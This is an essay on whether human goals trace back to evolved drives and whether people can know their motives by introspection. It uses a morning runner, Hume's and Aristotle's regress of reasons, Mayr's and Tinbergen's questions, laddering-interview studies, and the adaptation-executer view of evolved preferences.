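# Whether Human Goals Can Be Explained by Evolved Drives and Introspective Reasons

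## What are goals, drives and reasons?

A goal is something a person wants and acts to bring about, such as a degree, a clean kitchen or a child's recovery. Several fields study where human goals come from. Philosophers examine the reasons people give for what they want and ask whether those reasons come to an end. Evolutionary biologists look for inborn drives produced by natural selection. Psychologists and neuroscientists study how motivation works in the brain and how much people know about their own motivation. Asking why someone wants something can call for quite different kinds of answer. This is a problem for a familiar view that combines these approaches, which holds that if you keep asking someone why she wants a thing, her answers should lead back through her reasons and upbringing to something that evolved.

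### Why does she run?

A woman runs three miles every morning before work. When asked why, she says she wants to stay healthy. She means it, and it may well be true. But a neuroscientist, an old friend and an anthropologist could each give a different answer, and those answers could also be true.

The neuroscientist would point out that running changes how she feels. Some endurance runners get a "runner's high", a spell of euphoria with less anxiety and pain. About 70% of the amateur athletes in two studies had felt one at least once, according to Siebers, Canales-Romero and Fuss (2026), in *The Neurochemical Orchestra of the Runner's High*. In an earlier randomised treadmill trial with 63 people, the same group found that runners still felt euphoria after taking naltrexone, a drug that blocks the opioid system. This is evidence against the popular explanation that endorphins, the body's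 own opioids, cause the high. The runners' levels of endocannabinoids, molecules the body makes that act on the same receptors as cannabis, also rose. But endocannabinoids can't fully explain the euphoria, because they also rose after 45 minutes of walking, and only running brought euphoria. Siebers and colleagues put the peak benefit to mood at about half an hour of running, so she probably comes home feeling better than when she left.

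Her friend would bring up her father, who ran and took her along on Sundays. After ten years of morning runs, she hardly decides to go any more. The friend has a point, but may be overestimating the effect of those Sundays. Van der Zee, Helmer and colleagues (2020), in *An Extended Twin-Pedigree Study of Different Classes of Voluntary Exercise Behavior*, compared how much 50,690 Dutch twins, relatives and spouses exercised. The correlation was 0.58 between identical twins and between 0.31 and 0.42 for same-sex fraternal twins and siblings, who share about half as much of the DNA that varies between people, which suggests that genes play a part. *Genetic Influences on Exercise Participation in 37.051 Twin Pairs from Seven Countries* put the heritability of taking regular exercise at 48% to 71%, and found no effect of a shared family environment except among Norwegian men. Heritability concerns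 differences between people in a population, so neither result can settle why this particular woman runs. Her father both gave her half her genes and took her running, and it is very hard to tell from one family which explains her running.

The anthropologist's answer starts much earlier, with early members of the genus *Homo*, who had to find food on foot in hot, dry country. Marino, Sibson and Lieberman (2022) propose in *The evolution of human fatigue resistance* that selection strongly favoured those who tired slowly. In one version of the idea, hunters ran animals to exhaustion. Morin and Winterhalder defend this version in *Ethnography and ethnohistory support the efficiency of hunting through endurance running*. They found nearly 400 cases of such hunts from 272 locations, though they concede in the summary accompanying Scimex's *Is endurance running as good as traditional methods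 for hunting game?* that recent accounts are not direct evidence about the evolutionary past.

This last answer, that evolution made her want to run, is at best half right, because the same evolutionary history that gave her a runner's body also gave her the pull to stay in bed. The evolutionary biologist Daniel Lieberman, a co-author of the fatigue paper, also holds that humans never evolved to exercise. In Harvard Gazette's *Why run unless something is chasing you?* (2021), he describes people as nearly hard-wired to avoid unnecessary exertion, and in Harvard Magazine's *Born to Rest* (2016), he calls physical laziness "natural and normal". Selection favoured running when it served a purpose, and a three-mile loop ending at one's own front door would have wasted calories.

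### Ends, desires and motives

Philosophers often call a goal an "end". Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, uses the word for whatever a person actually pursues, whether or not she ought to, and explains different kinds of ends with the example of a two-mile morning run. If he runs just to be out running, the run is a final end, something he wants for its own sake. If he runs because he expects it to make him healthy, the run is an instrumental end. If he runs because he wants some aerobic exercise, the run is itself the exercise rather than a step towards it. Schmidtz calls this a constitutive end, one whose pursuit is part of pursuing a larger end. He could replace the run with half an hour on a stationary bicycle, perhaps to spare his knees.

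One run can be several of these kinds of end at once, and the kinds can change over the years. For example, a runner who started for her health might come to run because she enjoys it. Instrumental and constitutive ends make up most of a chain of reasons, the series of answers to a repeated "why do you want that?" The runner might say that she runs to stay healthy and wants to stay healthy to see her daughter grow up, and then have no further reason to give. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that every such chain has to stop at something wanted for its own sake.

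*The Unity of Motive* (Güver, 2024) defines a desire as a disposition to act towards some object. This explains why one desire can lead to many small acts. Wanting to run leads someone to set an alarm and buy new shoes, but it does not force them to go running on a given morning, since a stronger desire can outweigh it.

A drive is more primitive than a goal. It is an inborn mechanism that makes some states or objects attractive or aversive before a person reasons about them. Hunger is the clearest example, since a newborn is hungry without any idea of milk. If Lieberman is right, reluctance to use energy without a purpose is another.

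"Reason" is the word that causes the most confusion, because it covers both what moved someone and what would make her action sensible. Güver makes a similar distinction between "motivating" and "normative" reasons. Here, a motive is a desire or concern that helped cause an action, and a justifying reason is a consideration that makes the action sensible, whether or not it caused anything. If the runner doesn't care much about her health and goes out because it is the only half hour of the day when nobody needs her, her health is still a justifying reason to run, but it isn't her motive. If she sincerely tells people that it is, she is confabulating, which means giving a false account of her own behaviour while believing it.

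Not every cause of behaviour is a motive. Güver borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which someone shrieks at a face in the window. The face startled her, which explains the shriek, but she did not shriek to achieve anything. Similarly, endocannabinoids may help keep the woman running for years without being her motive for running.

Güver goes further and ties motives to what he calls focal desires. Someone queueing for ice cream has the motive of eating ice cream. She may also want a happy life, and ice cream may serve it, but that desire does very little to guide what she does in the queue. Many philosophers would instead say her motive is whatever she wants for its own sake. The disagreement matters when someone claims that people's "real" motive is always happiness, status or offspring. On Güver's view, they must show that a desire for that end guided the behaviour,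 not just that the behaviour served it.

### Mayr's warbler and Tinbergen's questions

Biologists faced a similar confusion over "why" and resolved much of it in the early 1960s. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. He listed four causes. The bird eats insects and would starve there in winter. Its species had acquired a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right cues, unlike the screech owl nesting next to it, which stayed. The shortening days had made the warbler ready to migrate. And a mass of cold air came through that day.

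Mayr called the last two proximate causes and the first two "ultimate" ones, and held that a complete understanding needs both. Biologists who miss the distinction think they disagree when they are answering different questions. Mayr quotes the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who noted that earlier writers explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Loeb contrasted this with the discovery that feeding tadpoles thyroid gland makes their legs grow at any time, even in the youngest. Both explanations are true, since the thyroid explains what sets off the growth and adaptation explains why frogs have such a mechanism.

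An evolutionary explanation is an account of why natural selection favoured a trait, and a proximate explanation is an account of how the trait works in the living individual, through brain, body and circumstances. "Evolutionary" is a safer term than "ultimate". Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, recommends dropping "ultimate cause" as ambiguous, because biologists use the proximate/ultimate pair for two different contrasts, immediate against historical causes and mechanism against adaptive function. In discussions of human beings, an "ultimate" cause could also be mistaken for a person's final and deepest goal.

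Two years after Mayr, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided the study of behaviour into four problems. For the runner they come out roughly as follows:

- **Causation:** what sets off and controls the behaviour now? The alarm, her motives, the chemistry of her brain.
- **Development:** how did it come about in her lifetime? The Sundays with her father, and years of practice. *Cultural variation in running techniques among non-industrial societies* makes the point that people inherit a capacity to run well and still have to learn the skill.
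- **Survival value:** what good did it do? Here, food that a slower or more easily tired forager would have missed.
- **Evolution:** by what path did the species come to have it? The route runs from upright walking to the endurance of later *Homo*.

Tinbergen's questions about the causation and development of behaviour are proximate, and his questions about its function and evolutionary history are evolutionary. He wanted all four to receive equal attention, as Taborsky (2014) recalls in a critical appraisal of the scheme. Researchers on human behaviour have not always kept proximate and evolutionary explanations apart. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011) wrote *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* because colleagues so often treated the two kinds as competitors.

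She runs for her health and wants health in order to live, but passing on her genes is not a further link in this chain of reasons. Each link is something she wants, and she need not want what selection favoured. If health is her only purpose, she will stop running once she is convinced that it is ruining her health, but she will keep running if she is convinced that no early human ever ran down an antelope. *The Last Word On Ultimate Explanations?*, a commentary on the paper by Scott-Phillips and colleagues, gives a similar case, explaining crying in evolutionary terms as a signal of an infant's needs. The infant need not know or intend this.

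Mayr insisted that an individual's behaviour is purposive but natural selection "definitely" is not. In *The Past Explains the Present*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue that neglecting this distinction has led to a whole style of bad explanation. Some psychological mechanisms do seek goals, because they regulate behaviour until the world matches a state represented inside the animal. Selection only resembles this process, because it also involves feedback. People confuse the two and conclude that because evolution maximises fitness, organisms must be trying to maximise it.

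### Three senses of "optimising"

The same confusion arises whenever somebody asks what a person is "optimising for". The phrase has at least three senses, and we need all of them to describe the runner.

In the first sense, it refers to fitness, which is what selection favoured. Fitness is the expected contribution of copies of one's genes to later generations, including through relatives. A claim of this kind is about the runner's ancestors and their surroundings. Tooby and Cosmides insist that present conditions do not explain an organism's present design, so whether the morning run helps her to leave descendants today is irrelevant.

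The second sense concerns what her reward signals reinforce. A reward signal is the brain's internal evaluation of an outcome, which changes what a person later wants and does. Dopamine carries many of these signals by registering prediction errors, the differences between received and expected rewards. Reinforcement can shape a habit without any planning. For example, her route may shift over the months towards the street with the bakery without her ever deciding to change it.

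Only the third sense has to do with what she represents and plans towards. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a bare formal version in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. A planner assigns a utility U to each possible outcome O, estimates the probability of each outcome given an action A, and picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(A) = sum over all O of U(O) × P(O | A)

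In Yudkowsky's example, someone's sister has pneumonia. Her survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0. Her chance of surviving is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it, so giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 0.3 for withholding it. The utility function assigns no value to penicillin itself. The drug is valuable only because it makes her more likely to survive, so a planner who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would immediately stop choosing it. This is an idealisation, and Yudkowsky says that human minds do not separate means and ends so clearly.

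Suppose a doctor tells the runner that she has a stress fracture. She changes her plan that afternoon, because she wants to be healthy and now needs to rest. Her habits take longer to change. She wakes up restless at six the next morning, and may keep doing so for weeks while the old expectations wear off. What selection favoured in her ancestors does not change at all. Anyone who says that she is "really" optimising for one of these three needs to explain why the other two don't count.

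### The thesis in two parts

The picture from the beginning has two parts. The first is that every human goal traces back to evolved drives through reasons, culture and experience. The second is that people can trace their goals back to those drives by introspection, a way of finding out about one's own mind that outside observers do not have. Either part could be true without the other. All of a person's goals might come from drives that she cannot detect, or she might know perfectly well what she wants and find that some of it does not trace back to any particular drive.

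The claim that evolved drives explain human goals is worth testing only if it specifies a drive and shows why that drive leads a person to have this goal and not another. Otherwise it is trivially true, because the brain evolved and every goal, even solving chess problems or collecting stamps, needs a brain. Mayr describes two birds that differ in how closely inheritance determines what they seek. A young cowbird grows up in the nest of another species, but once independent it seeks out other cowbirds, though it has never seen one. Inheritance fixes its preference quite closely. A gosling inherits a tendency to follow something, but what it follows depends on which moving thing it meets first. Many human goals could be like the gosling's, and tracing them to a drive would then be correct but would leave out most of the reason a person has that particular goal.

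Yudkowsky is pessimistic about the second part: "We don't know what our own values are, or where they came from". He thinks people can find out only through error-prone detective work, such as asking themselves what they would choose in hypothetical dilemmas. The runner's case gives his view some support. She can say that she runs for her health, but she could say so just as sincerely even if she actually ran for the quiet half hour. She can feel her mood lift, but if she credits endorphins, she is repeating something she once read and, judging by the naltrexone trial, is probably wrong. She remembers the Sundays with her father, but she can't work out from memory how much of her pleasure in them came from his genes. She also has to rely on the anthropologist for anything about hunting on the savannah.

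## Does a chain of reasons have to end, and where?

The best-known argument that chains of reasons must end also starts with exercise. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to keep his health, and when asked why, he replies that sickness is painful. Hume thinks the man could never give a reason for hating pain. The man might also have said that he needs his health for his work, that he works for money, and that money is "the instrument of pleasure". Hume thinks it is absurd to ask for a reason beyond pleasure.

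Hume used these examples to limit what reason can do. Reason can tell the man that exercise prevents sickness, but only his feelings can make sickness matter to him. Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, had used a similar argument some two thousand years earlier, while looking for the chief good in human life. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, he wrote, there would be no stopping point, and our desire would be "empty and vain". Put together, the argument runs like this:

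1. Whatever a person wants, she wants for its own sake, for the sake of something else she wants, or both.
2. If she wanted nothing in a chain for its own sake, the chain would have no last item.
3. A chain with no last item could not make her want anything in it.
4. She does want the things in it.
5. So every chain contains something she wants for its own sake, a final end.

Step 3 carries most of the weight, and neither Hume nor Aristotle spends more than a sentence or so on it.

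### Endless chains, circles and webs

One defence of step 3 is that nobody has infinitely many desires. That is probably true, but it doesn't cover every case. Someone who wants to get through each day mainly to reach the next could keep answering "so that I get to tomorrow" however many times they were asked why.

A better defence starts from how instrumental ends get their value. Yudkowsky's planner valued penicillin only because it made the patient more likely to survive. Suppose every item in a chain is like the penicillin. If V1 is the value a person places on the first item, and p1 is the chance she sees of it bringing about the second, then:

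V1 = p1 × V2, V2 = p2 × V3, V3 = p3 × V4, and so on for ever

Setting every V to zero satisfies all of these equations. So she could believe that each step in the chain leads to the next and still want none of them. Her beliefs about means can't explain why she wants anything, which is one reasonable way to read Aristotle's "empty and vain". This doesn't quite prove that endless chains are impossible. The person living for tomorrow might have an inborn fear of death that keeps each new day attractive, which would give her wanting a cause outside the chain. But most people would then say that she wants to stay alive for its own sake.

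Hume and Aristotle mention only chains that go on for ever, but a chain could also have no last item because it loops back on itself. Kilwinger and van Dam (2021), in *Methodological considerations on the means‐end chain analysis revisited*, found something like this when they asked 31 banana farmers in Uganda about their choice of planting material. The farmers sometimes wanted money to expand the farm, and sometimes wanted to expand the farm to earn more money.

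Suppose a farmer wants a bigger farm only for the money, and the money only for a bigger farm. If each has a 50% chance of leading to the other, each is worth half as much to him as the other, so both must be worth zero. If the money also buys food, which he wants anyway and values at 1, the money is worth 1 plus half the value of the farm, which comes to 1.33. The circle makes the money worth a third more to him, but only because he already wanted the food. In real circles of this kind, the steps also happen at different times. This year's harvest pays for next year's planting, so he never wants a thing for the sake of that same thing.

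Expanding a circle of reasons into a web doesn't explain why someone wants anything in it if she wants each thing only for the sake of the others. Suppose the runner's health helps her to work, her work supports her self-respect, and her self-respect gets her out of bed to run. It would be just as consistent for her to value none of them. A web does better at justifying her way of life. If she wonders whether it makes sense, she can reasonably answer that its parts support one another, which would give her a reason to carry on even though no part comes last.

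So I would be fair to call the argument sound but modest.

The argument shows only that each chain includes something the person wants at least partly for its own sake. This need not be the last thing she mentions. Schmidtz's runner can run both because he likes running and because it keeps him healthy, in which case running, the first item in his chain, is already a final end.

### One end or many?

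Even if every chain stops somewhere, the chains need not all stop in the same place. These two claims differ only in the order of their parts:

- For every chain, there is an end at which it stops.
- There is an end at which every chain stops.

Even if every chain of reasons ends somewhere, it doesn't follow that they all end in the same place. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* quotes the philosopher Terence Irwin's comparison to roads, which all end somewhere but not necessarily in the same place. In notes to a translation of Aristotle, Reeve makes the same point with the example that each boy may love a girl without all the boys loving the same girl.

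Readers have long suspected Aristotle of this mistake, because he moves so quickly to a single "chief good". *Aristotle on the Best Good* quotes J. L. Ackrill's defence that Aristotle's sentence is a conditional. Aristotle says that *if* there is an end we want for its own sake, and want everything else for the sake of it, and if we don't choose everything for something else, then this end is the chief good. On that reading, he supposes a single end without trying to derive it from the regress. The regress alone doesn't establish a single end, but Reeve suggests that Aristotle could support one separately, by arguing for a master science whose end includes the ends of all the others.

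Hume's argument doesn't require every chain of reasons to stop at the same end. One of his chains stops at avoiding pain and the other at pleasure, and in the next paragraph he calls virtue "an end" that is "desirable on its own account". Whether these ends all reduce to pleasure is a separate dispute.

### When "why?" has been answered

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe gives a different account of where the questions stop. She imagines someone who announces that he wants a saucer of mud. People would ask him what for, and if he replied that he just wanted it, they would still not understand him and would try to find out what he sees in it. He might see it as a symbol of something, find it delightful, or want something to call his own. Anscombe calls an answer of this kind a "desirability characterisation". Once he has given one, there is no point in asking what he wants the mud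 *for*.

An answer can end the series without describing anything good. In another of her examples, some Nazis are trapped and certain to die, and one of them sets up a mortar near a group of Jewish children. He chose the spot because it suits the mortar, and he wants the mortar in order to kill the children. Asked why he wants to kill them, he says that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour that way. This answer is monstrous, but it tells us what he sees in the act, and it ends the series.

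It is hard to believe that anyone is born with a drive to do what befits a Nazi. An inborn readiness to side with his own group may have played a part, but the fact that he has no more reasons to give is not evidence that it did. People run out of reasons at many different points. A lifelong supporter of Norwich City may have no reason for wanting the team to win except that it is her team. Other people stop giving reasons because they are bored or embarrassed by the questions, or because they have never thought about them.

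A drive can also motivate someone whose chain of reasons doesn't end with it. A hungry man might say that he is having lunch to keep his strength up for the afternoon, and that he needs his strength to finish a report, without ever mentioning hunger. The man who hates pain is a much better case for the view that chains end in drives, but the evidence for that comes from newborn babies, who also recoil from pain long before they can give reasons.

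Hume thought that final ends come from taste, his word for the faculty that makes things attractive or repellent, and that taste arises from "the internal frame and constitution of animals". Writing more than a century before Darwin's *Origin of Species*, he traced that constitution to a "Supreme Will". A reader can accept his regress argument and replace the Supreme Will with natural selection, upbringing or both.

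### The laddering interview

Marketing researchers have been putting something like Hume's questions to real people for decades, in what they call laddering interviews. The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology's *Laddering* traces the method to Dennis Hinkle, who described it in a doctoral dissertation in 1965. Reynolds and Gutman (1988), in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*, explain how to use it on consumers. A typical interview takes 60 to 75 minutes and goes roughly as follows:

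1. The interviewer asks for a difference between products, for example by naming three and asking how two of them are alike and unlike the third.
2. She asks which side of that difference the respondent prefers.
3. She asks, "Why is that important to you?"
4. She asks the same question about the answer, and carries on until the respondent has no more answers. Then she goes back to another difference and starts a new ladder.

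Van Rekom and Wierenga (2002), in *Means-End Relations*, reproduce a ladder that Reynolds and Gutman published from a study of airlines:

aircraft type → more space → physical comfort → get more done → accomplishment → self-esteem

A passenger prefers one type of aircraft because it has more space. She wants the space for comfort, and comfort lets her get more done. Getting more done gives her a sense of accomplishment, which matters to her self-esteem. Researchers sort such answers into attributes of the product, consequences for the user and personal values, and they expect a chain of reasons to follow that order.

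Reynolds and Gutman train interviewers to keep asking for reasons beyond physical comfort, where Hume might well have stopped. In one of their transcripts, a man says he likes a wine cooler after work because it feels good to drink something satisfying. Asked why that matters, he says, "Because it is. I just enjoy it." They treat this answer as a block, and the interviewer asks what he would drink instead. He says a light beer, but he finds it hard to stop once he starts on beer. He then falls asleep early and misses the chance to talk to his wife after the children have gone to bed. The value at the top of his ladder is "good family life".

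He may well care more about his marriage than about the drink, but he mentioned his marriage only after the interviewer changed the question. She first asked what he liked about a satisfying drink, and he told her. Then she asked why he would choose a cooler *over a beer*. Another transcript is more worrying. A respondent couldn't say why she drank coolers at parties, and when asked why her friends served them, she guessed that it had to do with "their self-esteem". Reynolds and Gutman put self-esteem at the top of the ladder, although she was talking about her friends.

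### Why lose weight?

Pieters, Baumgartner and Allen (1995), in *A means-end chain approach to consumer goal structures*, tried a written version on 51 marketing students, 32 women and 19 men, at an American university. Each student gave up to four reasons for wanting to lose weight. For each reason, they wrote why it mattered, and then why that mattered, in a row of three boxes. Pieters and colleagues didn't select students for wanting to lose weight, so some presumably explained a goal they didn't have.

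The students mentioned 342 goals, which the researchers sorted into 12 categories. Self-esteem came up most often (51 times), followed by physical appearance (46), being attractive to others (45) and health (38). To see which goals served as end points, Pieters and colleagues calculated the share of each goal's links that led to it rather than away from it. The share was 0.89 for happiness and 0.88 for a long life, compared with 0.16 for health and 0.08 for getting slimmer. Few ladders reached happiness or a long life, though, and each of these goals figured in only about 9% of the links. Links led most often to self-esteem, but nearly half of its links led from it to something else.

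These results fit the idea that different chains stop in different places. None of the 12 categories is pleasure or the avoidance of pain, where Hume said such chains stop, but the students had only three boxes in a row, which left little room to reach either. The average ladder had 2.3 goals.

Pieters and colleagues concluded that the goals form a strong hierarchy. They ordered the 12 goals from most concrete to most abstract and found far more links running up the order than down it (χ² = 80.08, p < 0.001). The test is weaker than it looks, because they derived the order from the same links. Sorting goals by how often links lead to them will tend to make links run upwards, even when the answers are partly random. They also removed some circles beforehand by deleting the return link when a student went from one goal to another and straight back.

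Even so, some loops remained in the published results. Van Rekom and Wierenga point out one between self-esteem, confidence and achievement. Almost as many answers led from self-esteem to physical appearance as from appearance to self-esteem.

The links between goals may matter more than the goals. Pieters and colleagues also asked the students how much they cared about losing weight. The goals students mentioned accounted for 27% of the variation in their answers, and the links they made between goals accounted for 38%. Adding the goals to the links did not significantly improve the prediction. The study had only 51 students, and the predictors were chosen because they fitted this sample, so the result suggests only tentatively that two people with the same goals can differ in how much they want to lose weight because they connect those goals differently.

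### Do the links run one way?

Van Rekom and Wierenga suspected that the interview itself produces the hierarchy. When someone says that A matters because of B, the interviewer asks why B matters, but never whether B also matters because of A. So the researchers asked about both directions.

They began with ordinary laddering interviews, asking 20 students at Dutch universities about future employers. From these they took the 11 things students most often named as ends, such as "feel fine", "satisfaction" and "get far in your career". They then posted a questionnaire to 1,000 students, asking for each of the 55 pairs whether each item was a means to the other, and 136 students completed that part. Many of them agreed in both directions. For example, 96% agreed that performing properly is a means to feeling fine, and 93% agreed that feeling fine is a means to performing properly.

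For each student, van Rekom and Wierenga estimated a number called ρ (rho), which measures how far a link in one direction goes with a link in the other:

exp(ρ) = (odds that A is a means to B, if B is a means to A) ÷ (odds that A is a means to B, if B is not a means to A)

If means and ends formed a strict hierarchy, ρ would be negative. Its average was 1.20, so the odds of a student accepting a link were about 3.3 times as high when the student also accepted the reverse link. On average, these students accepted about three-quarters of all links, and a student who agrees with nearly everything will produce many two-way links by chance. To allow for this, the researchers compared each student's answers with 10,000 random sets of answers that had the same totals for each item, and pooled the results.

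They repeated the study at a Dutch software company. After interviewing 25 employees about their work, they divided 24 concepts between three questionnaires and got back 146 of the 248 they sent out. All four samples leaned the same way:

| Sample | People in the pooled test | Correlation between the two directions | Average ρ | Pooled z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 121 | 0.28 | 1.20 | 3.22 | 0.001 |
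| Employees, version 1 | 44 | 0.26 | 1.56 | 2.18 | 0.015 |
| Employees, version 2 | 47 | 0.37 | 1.88 | 2.70 | 0.003 |
| Employees, version 3 | 43 | 0.43 | 2.30 | 4.62 | < 0.001 |

People varied a great deal. Among the students, 56% leaned towards two-way links and 36% leaned the other way.

Reynolds later defended the method he had helped to develop. In *A hard look at hard laddering*, Phillips and Reynolds (2009) compared studies that had tested for a hierarchy and reanalysed how the researchers had coded the answers. They concluded that the conflicting findings seemed to arise because researchers had broken the assumptions of laddering, and that results are clearer when researchers keep to them. The defence has some merit, because van Rekom and Wierenga took their concepts from the upper parts of the ladders, where "satisfaction" and "feel fine" mean nearly the same thing. Two-way links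 are much less likely between an aircraft type and self-esteem, since hardly anyone wants self-esteem as a means to flying on a particular aircraft. In the 2007 version of their work, *On the hierarchical nature of means-end relationships in laddering data*, van Rekom and Wierenga conclude more cautiously that the links are "not necessarily hierarchical" and that researchers should test for a hierarchy before assuming one.

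Two-way links don't undermine Hume's argument either. A student can believe that feeling fine helps her perform well, and that performing well makes her feel fine, while wanting both for their own sake. The questionnaire was about what is a means to what, so the answers don't show which of these things she would still want if it led to nothing else.

Repeatedly asking "why?" may not reveal what matters most to people. The students had also rated how important each concept was to them. Concepts with more links, counting both directions, tended to be rated more important (a correlation of 0.74), but a concept's height in the interview ladders had almost no relation to its rating (−0.09). These figures are rough because there were only 11 concepts. Van Rekom and Wierenga suggest that an interview may soon reach the most connected concept, and that further questions then lead the respondent away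 from it.

### What a ladder can tell you

Van Rekom and Wierenga still recommend laddering, because it gets people to put into words things they normally take for granted. It can reveal which links a person believes in and what she thinks makes something worth wanting. It is much harder to tell whether those beliefs moved her. The airline passenger says that space helps her get more done. To find out whether that is her motive, you would want to know whether she would still pay for the roomier plane after learning that she gets less done on it. The interviewer doesn't ask this, and it would take experiments to find out how accurately she could answer.

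It is also hard to know why someone doesn't mention a reason. Kilwinger and van Dam imagine two groups of farmers who both say that using less pesticide saves money, but only one group adds that it is better for their health. The other group might care less about their health, or might not know that pesticides can harm it. They might also be organic farmers, who never think about pesticide levels.

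The researchers' choices also affect the results. The Ugandan farmers produced 420 different links between 88 concepts, too many to draw, so Kilwinger and van Dam had to leave out the rare ones. When they counted every mention of a link, 15 of the 25 personal values appeared on their map. When they counted each farmer only once per link, and adjusted the cut-off to keep about the same share of links, only 6 did. A reader looking for the farmers' deepest values would get quite different lists from the two maps.

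### One act, several goals

An act can also have more than one line of reasons behind it, which a ladder doesn't show. In 2002, Arie Kruglanski and colleagues proposed goal-systems theory, which treats goals and means as a network in the mind, where thinking of one item makes connected items come to mind more easily. They call it equifinality when one goal has many means, and multifinality when one means serves many goals.

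Pieters and colleagues drew a simple example of such a network for losing weight. A person can lose weight by eating lighter meals, avoiding snacks or taking up a sport, and may hope that weight loss will bring both a longer life and more admiration from others. If she injures her knee and gives up the sport, she can eat lighter meals instead and still aim to lose weight. If she stops caring about admiration, she can keep dieting to live longer.

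Ying Zhang, Ayelet Fishbach and Kruglanski reported in 2007 that people judge a means to be less effective for one goal when they learn that it also serves another, an effect they called dilution. For example, someone who hears that jogging strengthens the bones as well as the heart may come to think that it does less for the heart.

The runner's three miles may also serve several goals, though she mentions only her health. If her doctor persuaded her that running does nothing for it, a chain of reasons based on her answer would lead us to expect her to stop. But she may still run the next morning because she wants the quiet half hour alone.

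## Did natural selection make reproduction a human goal?

People in rich countries are having very few children, although they could feed more than almost anyone before them. This is puzzling if, as Hume thought, people's final ends come from the constitution they share with other animals. If natural selection produced that constitution, reproduction seems the obvious final end for it to include.

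Tooby and Cosmides, in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), call organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a feature, such as the eye, that selection built because it solved a problem for an organism's ancestors. Past selection shaped the mechanisms that now produce behaviour. Any goals built into these mechanisms are ones such as staying warm or protecting an infant, and Tooby and Cosmides are sure that maximising fitness is not among them.

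Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman called Susan, who salts her eggs. Someone who thinks of people as fitness-maximisers will ask how the salt helps Susan to leave more descendants. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism, if any, gives people a taste for salt, and how well it matched their ancestors' need for salt and their chances of finding it. Susan salts her eggs because she likes them that way, so the first question may have no answer.

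### Why didn't selection make people want fitness?

A creature that wanted fitness, and always knew how to get it, would outbreed every rival. So why did selection never produce one?

Natural selection works only through past reproduction. A gene is common today because its earlier carriers left more descendants in the conditions they lived in. A person gets her genes at conception, and selection can't adjust her afterward to the city she grows up in or the job market she enters.

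A person can't easily learn for herself how to maximise fitness either, because the feedback comes far too late. A woman of 35 who is deciding whether to have a third child may be 80 before she knows how many grandchildren the decision brought her, and even then she can't compare them with the grandchildren she would have had otherwise. Other effects can't be seen in a single lifetime. The children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene, but any one couple's children may be healthy. Selection, as Tooby and Cosmides put it, "ran the experiment" over thousands of generations and kept the designs that did best.

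Natural selection apparently produced the Westermarck mechanism, which reduces sexual interest between people who lived closely together in early childhood. For most of human history, those people were usually siblings. In Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements where unrelated children grew up together in small groups, the children later showed little sexual interest in one another. They were eligible partners, so the aversion did nothing for their fitness.

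Which behaviour maximises fitness also depends on local conditions. In their 1990 paper, Tooby and Cosmides use the kibbutz to argue that no mechanism could maximise fitness everywhere. Any such mechanism has to rely on cues, such as growing up together. Children who grow up together are siblings in most families, but in a kibbutz they are neighbours' children. If every cue can accompany any outcome in some environment, no cue is informative in all environments, and a mechanism without informative cues can do no better than chance.

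This argument rules out only a device that works in every possible environment. People just need one that works in the environments they live in, and they can learn new cues. A kibbutz child, for example, can ask who her brother is. Tooby and Cosmides also think it is probably impossible to build a goal like "have as many offspring as possible" into any computational system. That is hard to accept, because anyone who has read a little biology can adopt that goal, and a determined man could pursue it by donating to sperm banks. But our ancestors had never heard of genes, and few people adopt the goal even now.

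### Sweet taste and cheap sugar

The liking for sweet food is a simple example of a want that no longer reliably serves the function it evolved for. Our ancestors were often short of energy. Those who liked sweet food ate more ripe fruit, got more energy from it and left more children, and over many generations the liking became universal. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky describes a taste bud as a sensor wired to circuitry that makes a person want more of what they have just eaten.

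The sensor responds to sweetness and cannot detect descendants. This hardly mattered when sweet things were mostly fruit and honey. But ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors ate, and people find it delicious for the same reason they like fruit and honey. Yudkowsky says that wanting chocolate leads to eating it, getting fat, going on fewer dates and having fewer children, but he gives no data for the last steps. He also says that nobody deliberately maximising fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. This goes too far, because sharing cookies is a good way to make friends.

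Saccharin is a clearer example. Tooby and Cosmides point out that it provides the taste that once reliably signalled nourishment, without the nourishment. Many people choose diet cola because it has no calories, so they can't want sweet things only for the calories. They want something sweet and also want to stay slim, so they satisfy the drive while avoiding the result that made selection favour it. Contraception similarly lets people have sex without reproducing.

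### The case for fitness-maximisers

Human behavioural ecologists, who study how people's behaviour varies with their circumstances, are more impressed by how well people adjust. According to *Partner preferences for resources adapt to income and gender economic inequality*, the field's core premise is that human behaviour "flexibly adapts to its ecology". A few researchers have gone much further. Austin Hughes, quoted by Tooby and Cosmides, wrote in 1987 that people can read their social surroundings and work out "with reasonable certainty" which strategy will maximise their fitness.

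The more common claim is that people behave *as if* they were maximising fitness. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* calls this idea, applied to all organisms, an "incredibly useful approximation". It doesn't require anyone to want fitness. Breastfeeding, for example, delays the return of ovulation, so it can space a mother's births sensibly even if she never thinks about spacing them. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, notes that behavioural ecologists generally treat how people make decisions as a black box.

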